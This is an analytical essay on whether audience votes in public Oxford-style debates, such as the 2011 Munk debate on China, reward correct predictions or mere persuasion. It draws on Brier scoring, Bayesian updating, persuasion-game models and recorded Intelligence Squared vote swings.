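# Do Audience Votes in Public Debates Reward Correct Predictions or Persuasive Ones?

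## What a debate vote measures and how a prediction is scored

In many public debate series, two sides argue for and against a statement, called the motion, and the audience votes on it before and after the speeches. The side that gains more support wins. The Munk Debates in Toronto, the Soho Forum in New York and the American series Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared U.S.) all work this way. Many of their motions concern policy or values. Others are predictive motions, whose truth depends on events after the debate, so it makes sense to ask whether the winning side turned out to be right. The same question arises in research on supervising AI, where one proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person choose between them.

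### One debate in numbers

On 17 June 2011, about 2,700 people filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a Munk Debate on the motion that the 21st century will belong to China. The historian Niall Ferguson and the economist David Li argued for the motion. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the journalist Fareed Zakaria argued against it. In the first vote, 39% of the audience were for the motion, 40% were against and 21% were undecided, according to the transcript published by Munk Debates, *Does the 21st Century Belong to China?* After the debate, 38% were for and 62% against, HuffPost Canada reported.

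The format is known as Oxford style. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes four parts: prepared opening remarks, a discussion among the debaters, audience questions, and short closing statements. The Toronto debate was similar, with six-minute opening statements followed by cross-examination and questions. However, Open to Debate keeps the result of the first poll from the public until the end, while everyone in the Toronto hall knew before Ferguson began to speak that the audience was almost evenly split. This difference could matter to the vote.

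The swing is the change in a side's share of the vote between the two polls. In the China debate, the pro side went from 39% to 38%, a swing of −1 percentage point, and the con side went from 40% to 62%, a swing of +22. The event's page, Munk Debates' *The Rise of China Debate* (2011), lists "Swing: -1% (Con team win)", which is the pro side's change. A reader who takes that figure for the winner's margin will think the debate was nearly a draw, although more than a fifth of the hall's vote had shifted to Kissinger and Zakaria.

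The gap between the two figures comes from the undecided voters and, most likely, from the design of the second ballot. In November 2010, the Munk Debates asked an audience of 2,600 to vote on the motion that religion is a force for good in the world. The second ballot had no "undecided" option, according to the pollster's report reproduced in Daily Hitchens' *Results of Munk Debate on Religion* (2010). The vote went from 25% for, 55% against and 20% undecided to 32% for and 68% against. The final figures for the China debate also add up to 100%, which suggests that its second ballot had no "undecided" option either. Without that option, the changes in the two sides' shares must add up to the share who were undecided at the start. The changes were 7 and 13 points in the religion debate, for a total of 20, and −1 and 22 points in the China debate, for a total of 21. Some of the gain may therefore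 come from people who were still undecided but had to pick a side.

The pro side's change alone also does not always identify the winner. If the second ballot offers only two options, the pro side gains more than its opponents only if it picks up more than half of the initial undecided share. For the debate on whether the European experiment has failed, Munk Debates' *Europe Debate* (2012) lists a swing of 1% and a win for the pro team. If the organisers used a two-option second ballot and more than 2% of the audience began undecided, the con side gained more.

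The difficulty disappears when nobody starts undecided, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2008 debate on whether the world is safer with a Republican in the White House, support for the motion rose from 29% to 46% and opposition fell from 71% to 54%. Munk Debates' *Global Security Debate* (2008) reports a 17-point change, which is therefore correct for either side.

An analysis published by Open to Debate instead leaves out undecided voters and compares each side's share of the decided votes. Before the China debate, 49% of decided voters (39 of every 79) were for the motion. Afterwards 38% were, a shift of about 11 points. The same two polls therefore give a swing of 1, 11 or 22 points, depending on the counting method. From here on, "swing winner" means the side that gained more percentage points of the whole vote, whether or not it ended with a majority.

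These figures don't show who changed their minds. In the China debate, all 21 points of undecided voters could have gone to the con side along with one point from the pro side, in which case the con side converted hardly any opponents. The totals would be the same if 10 of the undecided points had gone to the pro side and 11 to the con side, while 11 points of former supporters switched to the con side. The con side would then have converted more than a quarter of the people who came in disagreeing with it.

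Intelligence Squared has recorded individual changes of vote since 2012, and judging debates by these changes sometimes produces a different winner from the official rule. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell compared the official rule across 88 of its debates with a stricter one, under which a side wins only if it converts a larger proportion of both the undecided and its opponents than the other side does. The two rules produced opposite winners in six debates. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, which began with 57% for the motion and 25% against. The "for" side converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the "against" side converted 26% and 33%. Yet the "against" side won under the official rule, gaining ten points while the "for" side lost one, because 26% of a large camp is more people than 44% of a small one. O'Connell thinks either rule is defensible.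 The choice matters here mainly because it has to be made before anyone checks which side turned out to be right.

Votes can also be insincere. Harris (2015), in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*, told John Donvan, the moderator of Intelligence Squared U.S., that she and her friends had a system: start as undecided whatever they really thought, then vote for the side they preferred. An honest supporter who votes the same way twice adds nothing to the swing, but one who first claims to be undecided adds a vote to their side's gain. One who first votes for the other side also takes a vote from that side's gain, so thirteen such people in a hall of 500 could produce a margin of five points. Donvan assumed that too few people do this to spoil the result. Gene Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, is more careful in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. He counts only people who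 vote both times and expects the cheats on the two sides to mostly cancel out, but he still regards any margin under five points as a tie, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

Clerical errors can also make a reported result wrong. According to a correction in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate*, the organisers announced the wrong numbers as the final result in 2018. They had read out the answers to a separate question about whether people were open to changing their minds. The true final vote was 28% to 72%, unchanged from the start.

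### Performance, agreement and being right

Audience members vote on the motion without having to say who argued better, and the organisers infer from the change in opinion how well each side performed. Donvan described the vote to Harris as the audience's judgement of which side argued best, but the keypads in the hall offer only "for", "against" and "undecided". The Munk ballots are similar. Innovative Research Group's *Debate erodes belief that climate change is mankind’s defining crisis* (2009) records that audience members at a 2009 debate on climate change marked whether they agreed or disagreed with the motion, and that agreement fell from 61% to 53%.

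Organizers subtract the first poll because the final tally mostly reflects what people believed when they arrived. At a 2016 debate on whether Donald Trump could make America great again, support for the motion rose from 14% to 20% while opposition fell from 83% to 80%, according to Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate*. The pro side won the swing, though four out of five people in the hall still disagreed with it. Subtraction removes much of the influence of these prior beliefs, but not all of it, since sympathies can also affect which arguments a listener finds convincing. It also introduces a distortion, the underdog effect, in which the side with less initial support tends to gain more. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib after winning such a debate, called the voting mechanism "deeply flawed" for this reason.

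People read debate votes as evidence of which side is right, but even a fair vote would measure only persuasion. Annau (2023), in *Liberalism is too important to be rejected altogether*, describes attending a Munk Debate on whether liberalism gets the big questions right. The con side won by 14 points, and Annau took this as an indication that liberalism does not get them right. That inference holds only if sound arguments move audiences more than unsound ones, and the vote provides no evidence that they do. Donvan, however, tells losing debaters that the result belongs to "a particular audience on a particular night" and that the same debate elsewhere would have come out differently. A different audience would not change whether a prediction, such as that China will dominate the century, is correct.

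With predictive motions there is a further complication, because a vote may express a hope or a fear. The HuffPost Canada writer thought that many in the hall were afraid of a century with China on top, and that Li had tried to soften the prospect by presenting the Chinese government as Confucian and peace-loving. A listener who dreads an outcome may vote against a motion that predicts it, and so may one who thinks it unlikely. (The same writer gave a good part of the article to the debaters' shoes, and marked Ferguson down for thin soles and no polish.)

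### How to score a prediction

A prediction needs a deadline and a resolution rule before it can be scored. The rule states in advance what observation will count as the event having happened. The China motion had neither a date nor a definition of "belong". Ferguson's opening speech was more specific. He cited an International Monetary Fund projection that China would have the world's largest economy in five years, and said that China would be using a fifth of all global energy by 2035. Both claims have deadlines, but the first still lacks a resolution rule, because the ranking of two economies can depend on whether one converts their output at market exchange rates or adjusts for prices in each country.

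The forecaster also has to give a probability. "China will probably overtake the United States" is hard to mark wrong, whereas a probability of 0.9 commits the forecaster to something. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

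Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. (Some forecasting tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The table compares two hypothetical forecasters, who give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with a third who always answers 0.5.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
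|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the event happens, the bolder forecaster does better by 0.15. If it does not, the bolder forecaster does worse by 0.45. So 0.9 is the better answer only for events that happen more than three times in four. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state what one actually believes. Debaters have no such incentive, because a speaker who admits to being only 60% sure of the motion loses votes on the night, while feigning certainty brings no later penalty.

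A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster, since events with a probability of 0.6 fail to happen four times in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 should happen, for example. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, hardly better than someone who always said 0.5. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to the six events that happened and 0.1 to the other four would score 0.01.

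### Why a vote is not a probability

A vote share measures how many voters back the motion, not how likely they think it is to be true, so the 38% in the final Toronto vote is not a forecast of a 38% chance that the century belongs to China. If every listener put the chance at 38%, all of them would vote against the motion and the tally would be 0% to 100%. If 38% of listeners were certain the motion was true and the rest were certain it was false, the average belief would be the same, but the tally would be 38% to 62%. An "undecided" vote is no easier to convert into a probability, since it may reflect a probability of one half, the lack of a view, or Harris's trick.

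The vote can swing towards one side even as the audience's average belief moves towards the other. Suppose seven of ten listeners start by giving the motion a probability of 0.95, the other three give it 0.45, and each votes for the motion if they think it more likely than not. The first vote is 70% to 30% in favour. During the debate the con side raises serious doubts, and the seven fall to 0.65, while the other three rise to 0.55. The second vote is 100% to 0%. The pro side wins by a swing of 30 points, even though the average probability fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Organisers could avoid this by asking listeners for a percentage both times, and could also use the answers to calculate a Brier score.

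Yes-or-no votes allow a cruder test of the rule "trust the swing winner". The rule's hit rate is the share of predictive motions, among those that events have settled, in which the swing winner proved right. The test is whether that hit rate is above chance and above the hit rate of a simpler rule, "trust the side that had more support before the debate".

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a small set of motions cannot rule out chance as the explanation for a higher score. On 20 motions, random guessing would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. It would take around 150 motions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rule that is right 60% of the time from random guessing in a standard one-sided test. A 50% baseline is also too low if most motions turn out the same way. Organisers like bold statements, and if most bold predictions fail, always siding against the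 motion would beat 50% without using any information from the debate.

The comparison with the earlier majority matters more for deciding whether the debate added anything, since an audience that was already right needs no debate. Only motions on which the two rules choose different sides allow that comparison. In the China debate, the con side led by one point at the start and also gained more, so both rules choose Kissinger and Zakaria, and no outcome this century could show which rule predicts better. In the 2008 and 2016 debates, the pro side started far behind but gained more, so the rules choose different sides.

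## Whether hearing both sides should bring a listener closer to the truth

The swing winner can be a better guide than the earlier majority only if listeners learn something from the debate. Economists study when this happens using models in which one or more senders talk to a receiver, who makes a decision the senders care about. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main families of these models, one in which senders can withhold information but not lie, and another in which they can lie as much as they like without penalty. There are good reasons to trust debates under the first set of assumptions but almost none under the second.

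### When listeners can check the evidence

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a definition of a verifiable message that goes back to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A message is a set of possible states of the world that must include the true one. For example, a manufacturer that knows its battery lasts nine hours may say "nine hours" or "at least six", but not "at least ten".

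A suspicious buyer can get the truth even from this one seller. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer assumes the battery lasts exactly six hours, because a seller with a better figure would have given it, so the seller does better by saying nine. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, calls this scepticism and shows that listeners are more sceptical when they expect the speaker to have more evidence. Scepticism doesn't always bring out the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) that range from full revelation to none. For example, a customer who would pay a high price has no reason to prove it to the seller.

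The buyer's job is easier if a competitor also knows how long the battery lasts and wants the buyer to think it is bad. If the buyer's estimate is too low, the manufacturer gains by proving the truth, and if it is too high, the competitor does. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that such competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition is generally not enough when the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that the listener needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

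Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state that if in every state of the world some sender wants that state known, full revelation is the only equilibrium. A debate on a yes-or-no motion meets this condition, since one side wants the truth known if it is "yes" and the other if it is "no". Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that two opposed advocates can serve a decision-maker better than one neutral investigator because advocates have more reason to look for evidence.

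Rivalry can also suppress information, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. If each company can test only its own drug, neither will. With no tests, each sells to 25% of patients. If both tested, each would sell to 34%, but if only one tested, it would sell to 20% and its rival to 40%. If each could test the other's drug instead, the results for both drugs would be revealed. Debaters are usually in a position like this, since each can research and attack the other's case.

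The same model assumes that providing information costs nothing and that neither side can drown out the other with useless messages. Neither assumption holds in a debate where each speaker has six minutes to open and must leave out one fact to explain another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, a listener can be worse off with more speakers, because each speaker discloses less when others also disclose.

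The same argument can also win some listeners and repel others. An appeal to the sanctity of life, for instance, may persuade one voter to oppose abortion and convince another that the case against it rests on premises they reject. Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, prove that when a vote has only two options, debaters still make every argument that could change the result. But in their model, listeners are working out which policy suits their own views, and they judge each argument correctly, however the speaker presents it. Their finding is therefore more useful for motions about policy than for motions about what will happen.

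### When listeners cannot check it

The second family of models covers cheap talk, which means claims that the sender can make without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot verify. The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), models a well-informed sender advising a receiver whose aims differ somewhat from the sender's. In the model, the sender reports only roughly what it knows. For example, a department that always wants a little more money than the minister would choose to give can credibly say that its needs are "high" or "low", but the minister would not believe an exact figure. The further apart their aims are, the less information the sender can convey. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full revelation is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, but talk conveys no information when their interests are exactly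 opposed.

Debaters want votes whether or not the motion is true, and that is enough to make their unverifiable claims uninformative. If saying "I have studied this for thirty years and I am certain" won votes, every debater would say it, and a rational listener would ignore it. Adding a second debater with the opposite aim doesn't help, because the listener would ignore that debater's unverifiable claims too. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention an exception, found by Battaglini, in which two speakers can reveal everything through such claims ("cheap talk") if the question has several dimensions. Roughly, the listener relies on each speaker for the part of the question on which that speaker has no reason to mislead, but a single yes-or-no motion has no such parts.

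### Evidence about the future

Debates on predictive motions mix claims that listeners can check with claims they can't. When Niall Ferguson cited an International Monetary Fund projection in Toronto, listeners could confirm that the Fund had published it, but not whether it was right or how useful it was for predicting the rest of the century.

Neither side can produce the outcome, so the listener cannot learn the full truth. In the model in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020), two senders each choose a test of the truth, the receiver sees the results, and one sender's gain is the other's loss. Either sender can always choose a test that settles the question, so neither will accept an outcome worse for it than the full truth, and the receiver typically learns everything. This result fails when the senders have only a very limited set of tests, and competition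 can then reduce the information the receiver gets. In 2011, only weak tests of who would dominate the century were available.

Debaters could at least bring out everything known today that bears on the motion, which would give listeners a well-founded probability instead of an answer. Even this is harder than in the battery example, where silence is suspicious because the buyer knows that the manufacturer has measured battery life. A debater who gives no probability for a Chinese financial crisis in 2040 may simply not have one. Rivals are also less able to correct false statements, because they can use records to refute a claim about last year's growth but not yet one about growth in 2040. Debaters can partly make up for this by showing how often similar projections came true in the past. Listeners can check those results, but whether the past cases are similar enough remains open to dispute.

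### How far evidence should move a listener

How much a listener should change their mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

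Francetich and Kreps (2014) give an example with a die in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the die is loaded, in which case it shows a five one time in five instead of one in six. A five has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises her probability to 2/17, or about 0.118. Any other number has a ratio of 0.96 and lowers it to 8/83, or about 0.096. If the die is loaded, four throws out of five will move her away from the truth. But her average probability after one throw rises to 0.10064, because the rarer result moves her further.

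Francetich and Kreps prove that informative evidence raises, on average, the probability that a Bayesian gives to whatever is true. The proof requires the Bayesian to know how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. These probabilities are easy to work out for dice, but for a speech about the year 2035 they are most of what the debaters are arguing about.

Alice doesn't know whether the die is loaded, so she cannot expect the throw to move her towards "loaded". She gives a five a probability of 0.17, so her average belief that the die is loaded after the throw is 0.17 × 2/17 + 0.83 × 8/83 = 0.1, the same as before. This is the martingale property. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) explain in *Information Validates the Prior* that Bayesians cannot expect new information to shift their beliefs in any particular direction. If they did, they should already have changed their beliefs.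 The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials, in which accusers took both a woman's flight and her staying as proof of guilt, although at most one of the two could count against her.

### Tabarrok's argument and a reply

The economist Alex Tabarrok used this rule to question debate votes in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He reasoned that organisers can word any motion in the affirmative or the negative, so the two teams should be evenly matched on average. Individual debates will move the audience one way or the other, but if 30% support a motion before the debate, an average of 30% should support it afterwards. The Intelligence Squared votes he examined showed the underdog effect instead.

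Tabarrok considered two explanations. The first was that the larger side may have weaker supporters, or at least more people who could switch, but he doubted this because opinion in the world does not drift towards an even split. He preferred the second, that many "undecided" voters are lying. The undecided share fell sharply in these debates, which he thought was odd for rational Bayesians, and he did not believe that 30% of an audience had no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex.

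His argument treats votes as if they were beliefs. Suppose 70% of an audience think a motion has a 0.55 probability of being true, the other 30% think the probability is 0.10, and everyone votes for the motion if they think it more likely true than false. If the debate favours the correct side 60% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A debate that favours the motion then multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5, and one that favours the other side divides them by 1.5.

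| | Before | After a favourable debate | After an unfavourable debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of the 70% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Belief of the 30% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Vote for the motion | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Based on their own beliefs, the 70% will hear a favourable debate with probability 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51, and an unfavourable one, which changes their vote, with probability 0.49. They should therefore expect the vote for the motion to fall by about half, to 0.51 × 70%, or about 36%, even though everyone is honest and updates perfectly. Their expected belief is still 0.55, and by the same calculation the expected belief of the other 30% is still 0.10.

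Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give a well-known example of the same gap between beliefs and decisions. A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows this, but half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, 60% of all defendants. Bayes' rule fixes the judge's average belief at 0.3 and leaves the conviction rate free to double. (A defence lawyer who could order a conclusive investigation would bring the rate back to 30%, which is the kind of correction that Ravindran and Cui's model relies on.)

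Votes can drift towards either camp. If the 30% start at 0.45 instead of 0.10, both camps are equally close to changing sides. Everyone then votes for the motion after a favourable debate and against it after an unfavourable one, so the expected vote falls from 70% to about 50%, an underdog effect that occurs even though nobody lies. But if the 70% start at 0.90 and the 30% at 0.45, only the smaller camp can switch, and the expected vote rises to about 85%. Rational updating can explain Tabarrok's pattern only if larger camps are not usually much firmer than smaller ones, and nobody can check this from ballots that do not record confidence.

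The pattern also does not imply that opinion should settle at an even split. If the evidence were conclusive, every audience would end up unanimous. Across many motions that voters initially gave a probability of 0.55, they would expect about 55% of audiences to end up in favour, so average support would be near the middle even though no single audience was divided.

The shrinking undecided vote is also less odd than Tabarrok thought. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that Bayesians who learn something must on average become more certain. If people call themselves undecided when their probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, a debate of the kind above moves someone at 0.50 to 0.60 or 0.40, and they pick a side. The undecided voters may still have been lying, as Tabarrok suggested. That would explain the surprising fact that one evening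 settled what years of hearing the same arguments had not.

His rule must also be applied carefully when listeners disagree. Kartik and his co-authors show that people with different starting beliefs each expect new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. In the example, the 70% expect the average belief of the 30% to rise from 0.100 to 0.107, while the 30% expect the average belief of the 70% to fall from 0.55 to 0.53. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) reports similar results from experiments. Participants expected no systematic shift in someone who shared their starting belief and expected anyone else to move towards them, though the quality of the evidence affected their predictions less than it should have.

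Some philosophers doubt that rational people must always obey the rule. In *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, Kevin Dorst describes a student with no political views who knows that most people end up agreeing with one party about both guns and abortion. The student can predict that he will become more confident that whichever party is right about guns is also right about abortion. A standard Bayesian could not predict such a change in his own beliefs, but Dorst argues that it can still be rational for someone who is unsure what the rational opinion is. If he is right, a predictable change in an audience's beliefs would not prove that the audience was irrational.

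In this example, the swing winner is a poor guide even though the debate is informative. The pro side can never win the swing, because a debate that favours it changes nobody's vote. When the con side wins, it wins by 70 points, although most voters have moved only from 0.55 to 0.45. The 70% still benefit from listening, since they can expect their Brier score to improve from 0.248 to 0.238, but only if they judge the debate's reliability correctly. If the better performance had nothing to do with the truth and they still assumed that the better performer was right 60% of the time, their expected score would worsen to about 0.257.

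### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Debaters may also care about their own beliefs. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who want to be right but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's payoff is *w* × *v* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs they hold at the end, *d* is the number of times they change their mind, and *w* is how much they care about truth. If *w* is 2.5, a debater would change their mind twice to gain one true belief, but not three times.

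In the simplest version, the two debaters argue about three propositions, each true or false, which gives eight possible positions. Each argument rules out some positions, and a debater whose position is ruled out moves to the nearest one left. When the debaters care little about truth, both typically refuse to debate, and their accuracy stays at chance. When they care more, one often argues boldly, while the other chooses arguments less likely to upset their own beliefs and leaves most of the arguing to the first. Over a narrow range, caring more about truth makes the pair less accurate, because each adopts a mix of strategies that thwarts the other.

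These results assume that every argument is valid. Handfield and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, which can rule out the true position. Long debates could then lead debaters further from the truth, and refusing to debate became the best choice under a much wider range of conditions. Invalid arguments are especially hard to catch when they concern the future, because the error may not be discovered until the prediction fails.

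## How audience votes move in recorded debates

Audiences at public debates change their votes a good deal. Intelligence Squared U.S. held 119 debates between 2006 and the spring of 2016. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) calculated that the vote moved an average of 10.3 percentage points towards the winner. He left out undecided voters, which halves the swing in the China debate. Because the winner is defined as the side that gained more, the average would be positive even if votes moved at random, so only its size is informative.

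The size of the shift depends on the subject. Drutman and a colleague sorted the debates into five topics and found a median shift of 15.3 points on science and technology but 7.6 on politics. He suspects that audiences know least about science and technology and have few party cues to guide their votes on these motions. The largest swings were on the motions that men are finished (46 points), that end-of-life care should be rationed (38) and that college football should be banned (37). Drutman warns that the sample is small and that the audiences chose to attend.

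The totals can also hide a lot of movement. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* gives the individual changes for a debate on whether Western democracy is threatening suicide. Eight per cent of the audience switched from "for" to "against" and another 8% switched the other way, so about one person in six changed sides without affecting the result. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, and the "for" side won because it picked up most of those voters.

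### Smaller camps gain more

The economist Robin Hanson noticed the underdog effect in 2009, after a debate in which his opponent, Bryan Caplan, started as the clear favourite and lost ground. Hanson compiled the results of 27 Intelligence Squared debates and reported in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, that the side with less initial support almost always gained a lot. A reader commented that only one underdog in the charts had lost support, while many favourites had. The favourites' losses are better evidence of the effect than the underdogs' gains, because the undecided share fell in nearly every debate, and both sides can gain when that happens.

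Some published charts exaggerate the effect because they show each side's share of the decided vote. Alex Tabarrok's chart on Marginal Revolution, which used the same data as Hanson's, did this, and so did Drutman's later one. Suppose a debate starts at 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, and the undecided split evenly. Each side gains ten points, so the swing is a tie. But the favourite's share of the decided vote falls from 75% to 70%, which looks like a small win for the underdog.

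Drutman's charts show popular positions losing support and unpopular ones gaining it, most strongly on science and technology. But on politics and economics, a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one. Since his measure is biased towards unpopular positions, this pattern is probably weak on those two subjects.

O'Connell also found a weaker effect than Hanson's charts suggest. In most of his 88 debates, each side started with between 20% and 50% of the vote, and within that range he saw no clear advantage for the smaller side. But the "against" side won six of the seven debates that began with at least 60% of the vote for the motion. If both sides had an even chance, "against" would win at least six of seven about one time in sixteen. He saw no similar advantage for the "for" side in debates where "against" started far ahead.

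O'Connell also found that the "for" side did worse in the 11 debates that began with at least 55% for the motion than in all the others. In a rank test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.4%. He adds that he chose the 55% threshold after looking at the data, which biases such a test towards finding a difference, and that the 11 debates may differ from the rest in other ways.

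The effect also appears in the six debates where the official rule and O'Connell's stricter rule, which is based on the proportion of people each side converts, gave different winners.

| Motion | Vote before (for / against / undecided) | Change for | Change against | Official winner | Proportional winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces are dangerous | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 | +10 | Against | For |
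| Preserve net neutrality | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 | +8 | Against | For |
| Legalize assisted suicide | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 | +11 | Against | For |
| Break up the big banks | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 | +20 | Against | For |
| Smaller military budgets help America's enemies | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 | +8 | For | Against |
| Republicans need to move to the centre to survive | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 | +14 | Against | For |

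In all six debates, the official winner started with less support than the proportional winner. Three of them (on net neutrality, assisted suicide and the Republicans) are also among the six "against" victories in debates that began with at least 60% for the motion. So in half of those victories, the losing side had persuaded a larger proportion of the people available to it.

The proportional rule is also biased. O'Connell found that a side starting with at least half the vote almost always wins under it, because a few converts make up a large proportion of a small opposing camp.

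### Why the underdog gains

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If the starting vote is the same 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, and each side converts a tenth of its opponents and half of the undecided, the "for" side gains 12 points and loses 6, ending at 66%. The "against" side gains 16 and loses 2, ending at 34%. Both sides are equally persuasive, but "against" wins the swing by 14 points to 6 because it has three times as many opponents to convert.

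In O'Connell's records of individual votes, the more support the "for" side had at the start, the smaller the proportion of its supporters who defected and the larger the proportion of its opponents who came over. If larger camps had weaker supporters, a possibility Tabarrok considered, the underdog would instead convert a larger proportion of its opponents. The percentages are noisy for small camps. In a hall of 400, a camp of 11% is 44 people, so four or five people changing sides moves the figure by about ten percentage points. Still, the records show no sign that popular positions have unusually weak supporters, and the underdog can convert a larger number of people without that assumption because it has more opponents to convert.

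One of Hanson's readers objected that equal proportions are themselves surprising. If 90% of people hold a view, the reader argued, its arguments should convince nine people for every one the other side convinces, or the view doesn't deserve its support. Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* suggests a reply. In it, Caplan argues that the first vote already reflects the arguments an audience often hears, so a debater gains most from arguments the audience rarely hears. His example is an audience of young Democrats who seldom hear that immigration could hurt poor Americans. The less popular side will usually have more of these unfamiliar arguments.

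Novelty would also explain why Drutman found the strongest underdog effect on science and technology, if those are the subjects on which audiences have heard the fewest arguments. It could even be good news, since a listener who hears a sound argument for the first time ought to move. Caplan is less charitable. He thinks an unfamiliar argument wins votes when listeners grasp it at once and it sounds good, and he calls his own examples "sophomoric". The vote totals cannot separate sound new arguments from catchy ones. (Caplan also writes that a debater cannot lose when defending a position nobody initially holds. Such a debater has no supporters to lose, but still loses the debate if the undecided go to the other side.)

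A popular side may also lose votes because some people don't consider what the motion literally says until the debate. In his heaviest defeat, Caplan argued that anyone should be allowed to take a job anywhere. His side lost 4 points while the other gained 28, according to Bet On It's *Debate Results*. He believes that many New Yorkers first voted "for" because they thought of themselves as pro-immigration, then noticed during the debate how radical the motion was. On Econlib (2013), he describes this as a move from voting "metaphorically" to voting literally. He admits that this explanation is self-serving, and his one piece of evidence is that it accurately describes his own teammate.

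The same thing could happen with a predictive motion. Listeners worried about China might support the motion that the century will belong to it, then change their votes when they realise how much the motion claims, even though their forecasts have stayed the same.

Tabarrok's preferred explanation was that many "undecided" voters are lying. This works only if the underdog's supporters lie more often. Suppose the true split is 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, nobody changes their mind, and a tenth of each camp pretends to be undecided in the first poll only. The favourite then rises from 54% to 60%, and the underdog from 18% to 20%. For the underdog to gain 6 points too, its supporters would have to pretend three times as often. One of Hanson's readers suggested that they might, because people with unpopular views are used to hiding them, but there is no way to confirm this from the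 ballots.

Strategic voting could more easily decide a close debate than produce a general pattern. Before a Soho Forum debate on 8 December, someone on the "against" side published a newsletter proposing that supporters game the vote, and that side won by 2.43 points. Epstein doubts that the newsletter's few readers changed the result, but the forum marks it as "open to question". The margin is also within the five points that he treats as a tie. Close results are also common at Intelligence Squared. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) found that the two sides' gains differed by less than ten points in 30% of the 108 Intelligence Squared debates it examined.

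People who leave early can also produce a swing. If an audience has 60 supporters and 40 opponents of a motion, and ten supporters go home before the second poll, support falls from 60% to about 56% without anyone changing their mind. The Soho Forum prevents this by counting only people who vote in both polls, and Epstein says that ballots from people who vote in only one are not rare.

Hanson guessed that the format itself pulls opinion towards the middle, because giving a position half the time at a long, prominent event makes it seem closer in plausibility to its rival. If he is right, equal time would help a bad position as much as a good one. An experiment on vaccination, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, supports part of this. After watching a public debate that included opponents of vaccination, participants had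 less favourable attitudes towards it and were less inclined to get vaccinated. The harm was smaller when an advocate rebutted the opponents than when the advocate stayed silent, so what the speakers said mattered as well as the opponents having a platform. Public debate records cannot isolate the effect of equal time, because both sides nearly always get the same amount.

The arithmetic explanation has the best support of these. It is also the least interesting, because we can't infer anything from it about the quality of the underdog's case. Novelty and misread motions probably add to the effect in some debates.

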